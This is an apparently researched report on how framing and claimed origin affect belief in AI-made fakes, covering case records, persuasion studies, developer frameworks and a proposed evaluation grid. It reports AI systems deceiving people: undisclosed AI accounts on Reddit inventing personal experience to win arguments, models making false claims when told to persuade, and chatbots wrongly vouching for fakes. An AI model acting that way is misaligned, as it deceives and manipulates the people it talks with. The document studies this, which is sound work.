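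The most common fakes, 58 of the 112 cases, misrepresented what a prominent politician had said or done, which suggests that forgers often rely on a claimed speaker. In one recurring type, a voice resembling that of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced an invented fine, charge or restriction over slides or muted footage. The pictures were little evidence for the claim. The voice had to be recognisable, but many of these posts were also aimed at people who already distrusted the government, so prior opinion may have mattered as much as the voice or the name.

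### Genuine pictures with false captions

People can often mislead others without synthetic media. *AMMeBa* covers 135,838 English-language fact checks from 166 websites, up to November 2023. False context was the most common type of image manipulation throughout the period. AI-made images were very rare until spring 2023, then rose quickly. By the end of the study they were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits, but false context still accounted for most image manipulations.

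Two other sources also found that out-of-context images are a common form of misinformation. *"Image, Tell me your story!"* (2024) reports that fact-checkers consistently dealt with more out-of-context images than any other kind, and that fake images remained a small and stable share despite the arrival of generative AI. Both findings depend on which images fact-checkers chose to examine. *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (2020) instead studied images shared in Indian political WhatsApp groups. Journalists judged about 10% of the image shares to be obvious misinformation, and old images taken out of context made up about 34% of the misinformation images.

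These figures are old for such a fast-changing field, and *AMMeBa* notes that the balance may have shifted since its data ended. More recently, Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports that, according to Full Fact's annual report, misleading use of genuine information was still more common than outright fabrication in 2026. That comparison is vaguer and covers information of every kind, not only pictures.

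The popularity of genuine photographs with forgers shows that a false frame on fully realistic material is easy to make and apparently good enough. It doesn't show that the same frame would make a crude fake believable, so it isn't clear support for the hypothesis, even though the caption is the only false part. *AMMeBa* suggests that the method works, given its lasting popularity, but doesn't measure its effect. Forgers might favour it simply because it takes no skill.

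*AMMeBa* reports that in most of its out-of-context images, the false description was printed on the picture itself. Anyone who shared the picture therefore shared the frame too, whereas a caption typed beside a picture can get lost when somebody saves and reposts it.

### Fake bulletins and cloned news sites

In 2018, a video with BBC News graphics spread on WhatsApp, showing a newsreader reporting a nuclear conflict between Russia and NATO. It was not AI-made. A company had produced it about two years earlier as a fictional scenario, with an actor as the newsreader. It looked like a competent studio broadcast, but viewers had only the logo and the friends who forwarded it as evidence of its source. The BBC publicly disowned the video once it was circulating, and anyone could have checked whether the report was real by turning on a television. On WhatsApp, the film lost the explanation that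 it was fiction, so its framing changed while its realism stayed the same. This is close to the change an experimenter would make, but nobody recorded how many people believed each version.

During the 2025 Irish presidential election, a deepfake imitated a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. According to Newswav's *UK democracy under 'immense strain'*, it appeared three days before the vote and falsely claimed that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. Connolly and RTÉ could both contradict it immediately, and she won.

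Another case in the Full Fact collection, from December 2025, was a fake BBC article. It claimed that police had arrested Martin Lewis, a financial expert trusted by many British savers, for encouraging people to use a cryptocurrency platform. The fake only had to imitate the look of a news page, not a face or voice. It steered readers towards the platform, and some of their comments suggested that they meant to try it. This is one of the few cases with any sign that belief led to an intention to act, although Lewis's name may have influenced readers as much as the BBC's.

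The Russian operation known as Doppelganger applied the same idea to whole websites. It closely copied the design of outlets including *Der Spiegel*, *Le Monde* and *The Guardian*, and published its own articles at web addresses that resembled the real ones. The articles relied entirely on the outlets' names for credibility. Researchers exposed the operation in September 2022, after it had been running for some months. It continued, and in September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 web addresses that it was using. Its backers presumably had some reason to keep it going, but not necessarily that readers believed the articles, since the BBC's name only slightly increased belief in a message in the laboratory.

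### Forged leaks

In *Source Hacking*, Donovan and Friedberg use the term "leak forgery" for sharing forged documents to create a media spectacle. One of their examples is the attack on Emmanuel Macron's campaign just before the final round of France's 2017 presidential election.

The Media Manipulation Casebook's *#MacronLeaks* describes how anonymous users of 4chan, an online message board, promoted files that supposedly proved tax evasion. The nine-gigabyte collection mixed real campaign emails with forged documents about offshore bank accounts. On 5 May, WikiLeaks tweeted about the files, and 47,000 tweets mentioned the leak in the next three hours. Within a day the hashtag was trending worldwide.

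Journalists had debunked the offshore account claim by 5 May, two days after the first post about it. The real emails around the forgeries gave them support that no caption could, because a reader who checked a few messages and found them genuine had some reason to trust the rest. Macron's campaign correctly announced that the files mixed true and false documents, but a dishonest candidate could make the same statement to gain a liar's dividend.

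Macron won with 66% of the vote, so the leak didn't achieve its apparent aim. This doesn't show that forged leaks are harmless, because French law barred the national media from covering the affair for the last 44 hours of the campaign, which may have kept the files from reaching most voters.

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a recording appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. It was presented as a private conversation that somebody had recorded. Both supposed speakers denied it at once, and fact-checkers soon reported signs that AI had produced it. But the country was entering its pre-election media silence, which made it harder for the denials to reach voters. Šimečka's party came second, but many other things could explain that result, and the recording's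 effect on votes is unknown.

Fact-checkers can't always establish whether a recording is fake. In 2023, people shared one in which Starmer seemed to insult the city of Liverpool. Full Fact found no evidence that it was genuine and thought AI might have made it. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues explain that audio is harder to check than video because fact-checkers can often find the real footage used to make a deepfake video and compare the two. With a voice alone, there may be nothing to compare, experts often can't reach a conclusion, and a skilled human impersonator could have made the recording. A claim that the recording was made secretly also offers an explanation for why no other version exists.

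### Accounts and chatbots that vouch for fakes

The May 2023 picture of an explosion near the Pentagon is probably the best-known example of a crude fake with convincing framing. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* notes that it circulated as breaking crisis coverage. The picture showed black smoke beside a large building that didn't match the Pentagon, and parts of a fence merged into the pavement. One account that spread it posed as a Bloomberg news feed and had a blue tick, which by then anyone could buy. Share prices dipped for a few minutes. The local fire department said the same morning that there had been no explosion.

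The case fits the hypothesis, with some reservations. The flaws were easy to miss on a phone screen, so the picture may have looked real for the few seconds most people spent on it. Some of the selling may have come from automated trading. And the fake was exposed quickly because it showed a famous building in a busy city, where hundreds of people could check by looking out of a window.

Prominent people can lend credibility to a fake by sharing it under their own names. Elon Musk shared the Birmingham hospital image, which received more than 1.7 million views. A retired American general shared an AI-altered picture of the shooting of Alex Pretti, a protester in Minneapolis, and that post alone received more than 9 million views. Their large followings explain some of the reach, whether or not anyone believed the pictures because of who shared them.

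People also ask chatbots whether a picture is real, and a wrong answer works as a false verification mark. Full Fact put circulating claims to several AI chatbots and recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of the trial. Most of the models it asked about an AI-made picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight wrongly classified it as real. Some gave a correct answer days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. The forger doesn't control this kind of frame, and it reaches people who were suspicious enough to check.

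### Fakes that nobody caught

Fact-checkers can only record the fakes they detect, which they do largely by spotting flaws. Full Fact used visible or audible glitches as evidence in 68 of the 112 cases, and details that contradicted known facts, such as the wrong clothes on Maduro, in 63. Watermarks helped in 36 cases, and in 13 of those the mark was invisible and only Google's detection software could read it. A fake with no glitches, no watermark and no public event to check it against could easily have been missed. Fact-checkers also tend to drop investigations that reach no conclusion.

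Counts based on user reports have the same problem. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) covers 91,452 misleading posts from X, some AI-generated and some not. Posts were included because they had been flagged through Community Notes, the platform's system for adding corrections to posts.

Records of fakes in circulation can make realism look less important than it is when fact-checkers catch crude fakes more often than polished ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forgers release 100 crude fakes and 100 polished ones, and that 10 of the crude fakes and 30 of the polished ones spread widely. Fact-checkers catch 90% of the crude fakes that spread but only 20% of the polished ones, so their records contain nine widely shared crude fakes and six polished ones. A reader of those records would conclude that crude fakes spread more easily,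 although polished ones were three times as likely to spread widely.

View counts don't measure what people believed either. The most viewed item in the Full Fact collection, with more than 11 million views on X, was an AI-made picture of fictional characters at a protest in Turkey, which many people may have shared as a joke. An AI video of a cruise ship dumping sewage had more than 1.8 million views, but the comments were overwhelmingly sceptical. A fake video in which the Conservative MP George Freeman announced his defection to Reform UK had only about 2,000 views, yet it came up at Prime Minister's Questions.

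Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged belief from evidence such as comments. Comments are better evidence of belief than view counts, but commenters may be more sceptical, or angrier, than people who scroll past. Comments could be especially misleading for fakes that carry a trusted name, because in the WhatsApp experiment the BBC's name made people more inclined to stay silent.

A record of one widely believed fake can't show whether people believed it because of its framing or its realism, since viewers weren't randomly assigned to see the same file under different descriptions. Reused files come closest to that comparison. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (October 2026) reported that an AI-made clip of an explosion, in circulation since 2025, had reappeared with false claims about Ukrainian military losses. If a platform released the reactions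 to such a clip under each caption, researchers could compare the captions while realism stayed fixed, though they would still have to allow for differences in the accounts that posted it, the audiences that saw it and the news on the day.

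## What current evaluations of AI persuasion measure

Fact-checkers see a fake only after someone releases it. AI developers and government institutes try to judge the danger earlier by testing what a model can do, mostly in two ways. In one kind of test, people or software try to tell a model's output from real photographs, voices or video. In the other, a model argues with people, and researchers compare the change in their opinions with the change in a control group.

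### Telling real pictures from generated ones

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, describes a small test in which visitors to a web page saw 20 pictures of people, one at a time, and marked each as real or AI-made. The real pictures came from a public collection of captioned images. To make the fakes, Pavão ran captions of real pictures through the image generator Midjourney several times each and kept the most realistic results.

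The 165 visitors completed 233 sessions and spent about 7 seconds on each picture. They correctly identified 55.8% of the real pictures and 51.8% of the AI-made ones, which gives a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 0.19, close to guessing. Accuracy for individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87%.

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, ran a test with 50,444 people and 599 images, 450 of them AI-generated. They define photorealism by how often people misjudge the images, so a generator scores well when viewers can't tell its pictures from photographs. Accuracy depended on the complexity of the scene, the kinds of flaws in the image, how long people saw it and whether the researchers had hand-picked it.

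Software can replace the viewers, but simple edits to an image can make it less accurate. Kamali and colleagues cite one study in which cropping, resizing and compressing images cut detectors' accuracy from 90% to 85%, and another in which similar changes left detectors little better than guessing. A detector's score also shows only whether a file contains traces of generation that software can find, so a detector could flag a picture that fools every human viewer.

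Detection tests are a good measure of how realistic synthetic media is, but not of whether people believe its claims. One of Pavão's prompts asked for a woman smiling outside a restaurant, a picture that makes no claim anyone would dispute. Participants also know that some of the pictures are fake and are not told where any of them came from.

### Changing minds in conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, report what they believe was the largest study of AI persuasion at the time. The team included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their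 average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation.

A model told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points. Some of the extra persuasion came with false information. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

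The researchers varied the model, its training, its style of argument and the information it had about the participant. They did not vary what participants knew about who was talking to them. Everyone read a consent form saying they might talk with an AI model.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people gave more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with a model than after one with a professional fundraiser. Every conversation was about this real charity, so the experiment doesn't measure how much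 a model could raise for an invented one.

The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, which made the comparison fair but left the effect of knowing unmeasured. One result gives indirect evidence about that effect. When the researchers limited the model to human message lengths and typing speeds, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like, but it persuaded them 4.2 points less. Its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and seeming human evidently didn't make up for saying less. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis that frames matter most, at least for arguments, because the limits changed both the content and how human the model seemed.

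When the researchers questioned people again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Changing the stated author

In 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic measured persuasion by asking people to rate their support for a claim before and after reading an argument for it, written by either a person or a Claude model. They used 56 claims about emerging issues on which few people had firm views. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) used four of those claims and varied the stated author instead of the actual one.

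In one study, GPT-4o wrote one message for each policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were not told who wrote it. On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

| Comparison | Difference in support | 95% interval |
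|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on their willingness to share it. Of those given the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so inattention doesn't explain the result. The first interval suggests that the label removed less than a fifth of the message's effect, if it removed anything. The comparison with a human author is compatible with a larger loss, and among people who believed their label the gap was 1.82 points, just short of significance. Older participants did respond less to the AI label than to the human one.

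Both labels were flattering, though. An "AI-made" notice on a platform doesn't call the AI an expert, and someone alleging a forgery is unlikely to either. The experiment also had no distrusted source, whereas Hovland and Weiss used *Pravda*.

Other studies did find a penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another study, people liked vaccine messages less when they seemed to come from an AI rather than an authority such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the survey also reports a study in which revealing AI authorship made the source seem less competent without changing how people rated the advice or whether they meant to use it.

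Studies may disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Asking people how persuasive a message is invites them to judge its author, while asking their view of the policy before and after the message doesn't. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier work in which ratings of a political message's quality did not necessarily match its effect on attitudes. Wang and colleagues found the same mismatch with the AI label on their mock BBC article.

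### What developers and governments look for

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) announced one for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the framework's current version (2026), a model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model". Google calls the threshold exploratory. The wording fits a chatbot that talks somebody into a bad investment better than it fits the minister's clip, because people who hear the clip never interact with the model that made it.

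*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the tests behind the threshold. Google DeepMind ran nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India, using simulated investments and choices of dietary supplement. Participants either used a non-AI baseline, talked with a model instructed to manipulate them, or talked with a model given no such explicit instructions. The researchers measured how often the model tried manipulative tactics and whether it changed minds. Success in one domain did not predict success in another, and the models were least successful on health.

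These conditions vary how hard the model tries to persuade participants, but not who participants think it is. King says the team will next study image, audio and video inputs, and models that act as agents.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included persuasion among the risks it tracked. The highest risk level for persuasion was a model whose content could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, a definition that treats persuasiveness as a property of the content. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tracks three other areas instead. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

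OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepting that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but denying that this excused OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework again, this time because a model called Astra had come close to a critical level of cybersecurity skill.

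OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets its legal obligations, still lists harmful manipulation alongside cybersecurity, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names the same four risks for developers of the most capable models to assess.

| Test | What participants do | Stated origin |
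|---|---|---|
| Pavão | Mark pictures as real or AI-made | None given |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Discuss a policy with a model | Possibly an AI model, for everyone |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Discuss a policy or charity with a person or a model | None given |
| King | Make choices about money or health | Not varied |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Read an argument for a policy | Expert AI, human expert or none |

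Only the academic study of labels varied the stated origin of its messages. Those messages were policy arguments, so the result is weak evidence about recordings, as with the *24hr Nation* articles.

### Captions, backstories and personas

Someone who uses AI to fake a clip of a minister can also use a language model to write the caption calling it a leak, a nervous message to a journalist from a supposed aide, a fake news page, and replies to anyone who asks questions. Detection tests cover only the clip. Conversation tests cover the replies, but the researchers decide what participants are told about who is speaking.

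The best evidence that models supply false identities comes from an experiment that many people considered unethical. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The moderators later released the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts.

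| What the comment did | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Cited an outside source, such as a law or a report | 74.8% |
| Claimed authority from personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referred to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
| Claimed an identity in the first person | 42.9% |
| Claimed formal credentials | 3.9% |

The models' comments rarely included claims of qualifications. Claims of relevant personal experience were far more common, and these are harder to check than a degree. For example, one comment began a point with "I work in tech" and then described construction workers the writer had supposedly met.

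Jaidka and Ahmed contrast this with earlier studies of human comments on the forum, most of which made no claim to authority. Those comments came from different threads, so topics may explain some of the gap. A language model did the labelling, and the researchers found no systematic errors in its identity labels when they checked a sample of 100 comments. The Zurich system was instructed to disregard ethics, and it wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, from which another model chose one. The percentages therefore describe a system built to win arguments, and an ordinary chatbot would probably invent fewer identities.

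Each account reportedly earned between 6 and 12 deltas, the forum's marker for a changed opinion. But the analysis covers only what the comments contained, so it can't show whether the invented experience made them more persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues offer a reason to think it might have. They suspect that authorship labels did little in their experiment because GPT-4o's messages relied on logic and evidence, which seem credible whoever wrote them. They expect AI labels to reduce persuasion more when the text sounds personal and human. This seems right, because a story about working in tech isn't evidence once readers know that an AI invented it.

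Some research tests whether models can maintain a false identity. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) gave small models eight personas, each with an ideology, a tone and a style, and had them reply to 180 threads from the same forum. The researchers scored how well the replies fitted the persona, which measures how well the models produce a frame but not how the frame affects readers.

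Leaving out the frame could lead a developer to rank models wrongly. Suppose, with invented numbers on a seven-point scale, that average belief is 4.4 for model A's clip of the minister and 4.0 for model B's. Model A refuses to write a false backstory, but model B writes one that raises belief in its clip to 4.8. A test of the clips alone would rate model A as more dangerous.

### The case for testing outputs alone

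Output tests are cheap to run. Pavão needed a web page, 120 pictures and some volunteers, while the 2026 comparison with human experts recruited 295 persuaders and paid some of them £140 an hour. Developers release new versions of their models often, so cost matters. Google plans to check later versions of a model partly with lighter, automated forms of its tests, and a detection test suits that schedule better than a study with thousands of people.

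These tests are also repeatable, since a laboratory can show the same pictures to new viewers next year. Kamali and colleagues published their images and all 749,828 responses. A provenance frame is harder to hold constant because trust in the BBC differs between countries and over time, and the meaning of a blue tick on Twitter has changed.

The argument from attribution is probably the most serious. A developer controls how realistic a model's pictures are but not which account posts them or what label a platform adds. Google's threshold counts only the harm beyond what would occur without generative AI, and anyone can type "leaked audio" without AI. By that standard, model B's 0.8 points would count against it only if the forger couldn't easily have written something as good.

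That objection works for a two-word caption, but much less well for a persona that has to answer strangers for months. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that a shortage of human workers has historically limited disinformation and scams, and that models could remove this limit. They also cite reports, including one by Anthropic from September 2026, that covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. In these conversations, the model produces the frame as well as the message, so the frame is part of what the developer has released.

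Output tests depend on context more than their defenders suppose. Pavão kept only the best of several attempts, and Kamali and colleagues chose 450 AI images from more than 3,000, so the scores partly reflect the judgment of whoever made the selection. This is realistic, because forgers select too, but it weakens the claim that the score measures the model alone. Scores also depend on viewing time. In Pavão's test, accuracy was close to chance for quick answers and rose when people looked longer, and on a real platform the design of the feed strongly influences how long people look.

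## An evaluation that varies the claimed origin

To test whether a false stated origin makes a model's output riskier, an evaluation could show every version of an item with every stated origin. Two published experiments each do part of this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* put true and false labels on both photographs and AI-generated faces, but faces contain no claim for people to believe or doubt. Spearing and colleagues crossed a deepfake warning with a witness's reputation, but used only one fake.

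### Sixteen versions of one clip

Suppose evaluators want to test a new model using the minister's pension clip. They write one script and make four versions: a transcript, a clip from an older generator, a clip from the new model, and a recording of an actor playing the minister. They present each version in four ways: with no stated origin, as a post by an anonymous account, under the name of a reputable outlet, and with an "AI-made" label. They randomly assign each participant to one of the 16 combinations. Another group reads only a short background briefing, so the evaluators can measure what people believe without the clip.

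The actor's recording counts as genuine because the minister said those words in the story. Some of the 16 combinations are deceptive in opposite ways. Putting the outlet's name on a fake is source misattribution, and labeling the actor's recording "AI-made" is a false accusation.

This grid always pairs a genuine recording with a true claim. To separate authenticity from truth, evaluators could add posts like those Höltervennhoff and colleagues used, in which some AI images illustrate true claims and some genuine photographs illustrate false ones. These posts should concern real but obscure events, because answers about invented events can't be right or wrong in the ordinary sense. Spearing and colleagues point out that their fictional case had no true culprit, so they could measure how far people accepted the accusation but not how accurate they were.

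Using an invented minister limits the harm to participants and avoids noise from their earlier opinions. It also narrows the result, because participants know nothing about the minister that a fake could contradict. Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning may work better when a fake contradicts what people know about a famous person.

A single script could suit one generator better than the other, so the evaluators need several scripts, and they should pretest the clips. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) matched videos made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney to human-made footage on the same topics, had 100 people rate 12 videos each, and kept 21 matched pairs from 58 candidates. Each video received only about 21 ratings, whereas the study of faces calculated that it needed about 40 per image to estimate the image's average on a 100-point scale to within 6 points. Evaluators should also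 fix the rule for selecting clips in advance, such as "the best of four attempts", and apply it to both generators. Otherwise the measured effect of realism will partly reflect how much effort they put into each one.

Participants then answer separate questions about whether the government will freeze pensions (claim belief), what they think of the minister (attitude), whether they would share the post, and whether the recording is genuine (perceived authenticity). The authenticity question should come last because it alerts people to the possibility of a fake. Spearing and colleagues also mixed in unrelated questions to disguise the study's purpose, and labelled the middle of their scale "Impossible to say", which gives people a sensible answer when the evidence is poor.

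### What each comparison measures

The invented averages below show how strongly people believe, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the government will freeze pensions. The standard deviation is 1.5. The effect of the outlet's name is much larger than the one measured for the BBC on WhatsApp, to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Version | No origin | Anonymous account | Reputable outlet | "AI-made" label | Average |
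|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Older generator | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| New model | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Genuine recording | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Average | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 2.6 | |

Each quantity of interest is a subtraction between cells or averages.

| What it measures | Calculation | Points | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, averaged over origins | 3.2 − 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
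| Outlet's name, averaged over versions | 3.9 − 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.73 |
| Realism with no stated origin | 2.8 − 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Realism under the outlet's name | 4.4 − 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| Interaction of realism and the outlet's name | 1.2 − 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Discernment with no stated origin | 3.1 − 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Discernment under the outlet's name | 4.7 − 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.20 |

Here "realism" compares the new model with the older generator, and "discernment" compares the genuine recording with the new model's fake.

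Suppose the developer treats a model as risky if its clips raise belief by at least 0.2 SD (0.3 points) more than a transcript does. With no stated origin, the new model's clip raises belief by 0.1 points more than the transcript, so the model looks safe. Under the outlet's name, the difference is 1.1 points, more than three times the limit. The name alone doesn't explain the increase, because the older generator's clip does slightly worse than the transcript under the same name.

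The outlet's name adds 1.6 points to the new model's clip but only 0.6 to the older generator's, so in this example a large framing effect nearly requires a convincing clip. An evaluator who reported only the averages would miss this and see only that the name has about twice the effect of realism, which seems to support the hypothesis that frames matter more.

The name also raises belief in the genuine recording by 1.6 points, so discernment stays at 0.3. The "AI-made" label lowers belief in the new model's clip by 0.2 points and in the genuine recording by 0.1, so discernment rises to 0.4.

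### How many people it takes

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. To compare two cells whose true averages differ by $d$ SDs, the number of people needed in each is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.68}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it combines the random error of four averages instead of two, which doubles the number of people needed in each cell.

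| Comparison | True size | People per cell | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells | 0.2 SD | 392 | 784 |
| Interaction in a 2 × 2 design | 0.2 SD | 784 | 3,136 |
| Interaction in a 2 × 2 design | 0.1 SD | about 3,140 | about 12,500 |

Detecting an average effect over many cells takes far fewer people per cell. With 98 people per cell, a study can detect a 0.2 SD effect of the outlet's name averaged over all four versions of the clip, because four cells contribute to each side of the comparison. A grid of that size could therefore give a good estimate of the average framing effect but almost no information about whether the effect depends on realism.

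*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, explains that the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of a main effect. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, detecting it with the same power takes 16 times as many people. A study with 80% power to detect the main effect would have only 10% power to detect that interaction, and the few estimates that reached statistical significance would on average be more than three times the true size.

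Evaluators may instead want to know whether an effect disappears under some condition, such as whether the outlet's name stops affecting belief when the fake is crude. *No-way Interactions*, a 2014 post on the research methods blog Data Colada, shows that this takes at least twice as many people per cell as detecting the original effect. If the effect shrinks by 70% instead of disappearing, detecting the change takes four times as many. Psychologists seldom recruit that many people, and *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, which examined 159 studies in influential journals, found that the median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%.

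A small study that finds no framing effect is weak evidence that there isn't one. With 50 people per group, a study has about a 17% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 SD. Even if it finds no difference, its 95% interval runs from about −0.39 to 0.39 SD, which includes the effect of the BBC's name and most of the gaps between better and worse fakes. Narrowing that interval to 0.1 SD either side of zero takes about 770 people per group.

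Even the larger studies can miss small interactions. Spearing and colleagues planned for about 250 people per cell, enough to detect an interaction of 0.4 SD. They found one of about 0.46 SD, but would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.2 SD.

The full grid needs 12,544 participants, with 784 in each of 16 cells. At the £1.05 that Spearing and colleagues paid each participant for a seven-minute study, that is about £13,000 before the recruitment platform's fees. For routine checks of new model versions, an evaluator could run four cells for about £3,300, testing the older generator and the new model, each with no claimed origin and with the outlet's name. Both figures are small compared with the cost of releasing a model, though making and pretesting the clips would add to them.

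Showing each person several items also saves money. In simulations in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, designs in which the same people see more than one condition increased power by 75%. But people who see several clips may work out what the study is about.

### Choices that change the answer

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) tested 1,093 people in Britain with a high-quality deepfake of Tom Cruise. Without a warning, 32.9% of people who saw the deepfake among genuine clips noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of people who saw only genuine clips. Others were warned that at least one of their five videos was fake. Of these, 21.6% picked only the deepfake, and nearly half picked more than one video. Warning participants would therefore make genuine clips look less believable than they are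 in ordinary use.

The usual solution is to hide the study's purpose. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) presented its deepfake study to participants as one about communication styles, then dropped those who had known its real subject. Consent forms make this harder. The form used in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) stated that information in the study might not be accurate, which is honest but also a mild warning. Every group in the grid should read the same sentence so that it can't cause differences between them, though it may still lower belief overall.

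Forcing people to look at a label can overstate its effect in ordinary use. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds, and acknowledge that people may overlook warnings in ordinary use. Platforms also often fail to label AI content. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which only 61% of test uploads carrying standard signals of AI origin received a label. If a label lowers belief by 0.2 points when everyone reads it, but only 61% of AI clips carry it and half of viewers notice it, the average reduction is about 0.06 points. Evaluators could measure the effect under forced attention and scale it down in this way, or put the label in a scrolling feed and average over all viewers, including those who missed it.

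The share of fakes in the feed could matter too, but the evidence conflicts. Detection tests often use equal numbers of real and fake items, as *Synthetic Realities* did with 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips, whereas fakes are presumably much rarer in most people's feeds. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports that people who saw mostly true or mostly false headlines made more errors, and faster ones, on the rarer kind. If so, a test in which half of the items are fake would underestimate how many fakes people believe in an ordinary feed. *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024) varied the share of false headlines from 17% to 83% among 2,735 Americans. It found no effect on discernment or on how accurate people thought the headlines were, though more false headlines reduced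 trust in the news and made people overconfident. An evaluator can't assume either result holds for video, so it would be sensible to run part of the grid with a second, lower share of fakes.

Labels may also work differently in a mixed feed. The study of faces describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which calling an Airbnb profile AI-written lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles. An evaluation that shows each person one labelled clip might miss that effect.

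It is hard to create a condition with no frame. Spearing and colleagues told everyone who saw their video that it was from a local podcast and "had surfaced on social media". Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2022) warn in *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research* that a reputable university may lend legitimacy to false claims just by mentioning them in a study. Showing the clip in a mock feed among ordinary posts would weaken that implied endorsement, though a feed adds other cues, such as likes and account names.

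Finally, the result depends on who takes part. If an unfamiliar accent hides flaws in a synthetic voice, a panel in one country might rate a voice clone as safer than listeners elsewhere would. The review by Ching and colleagues also found studies in which people with higher cognitive ability were less likely to find deepfakes credible. Volunteers on research platforms may differ from the public in both cognitive ability and familiarity with an accent. Evaluators should recruit from the population they are worried about, and they will need larger samples if they want to test whether the outlet's name affects some groups more than others.

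### Asking again later, and debriefing everyone

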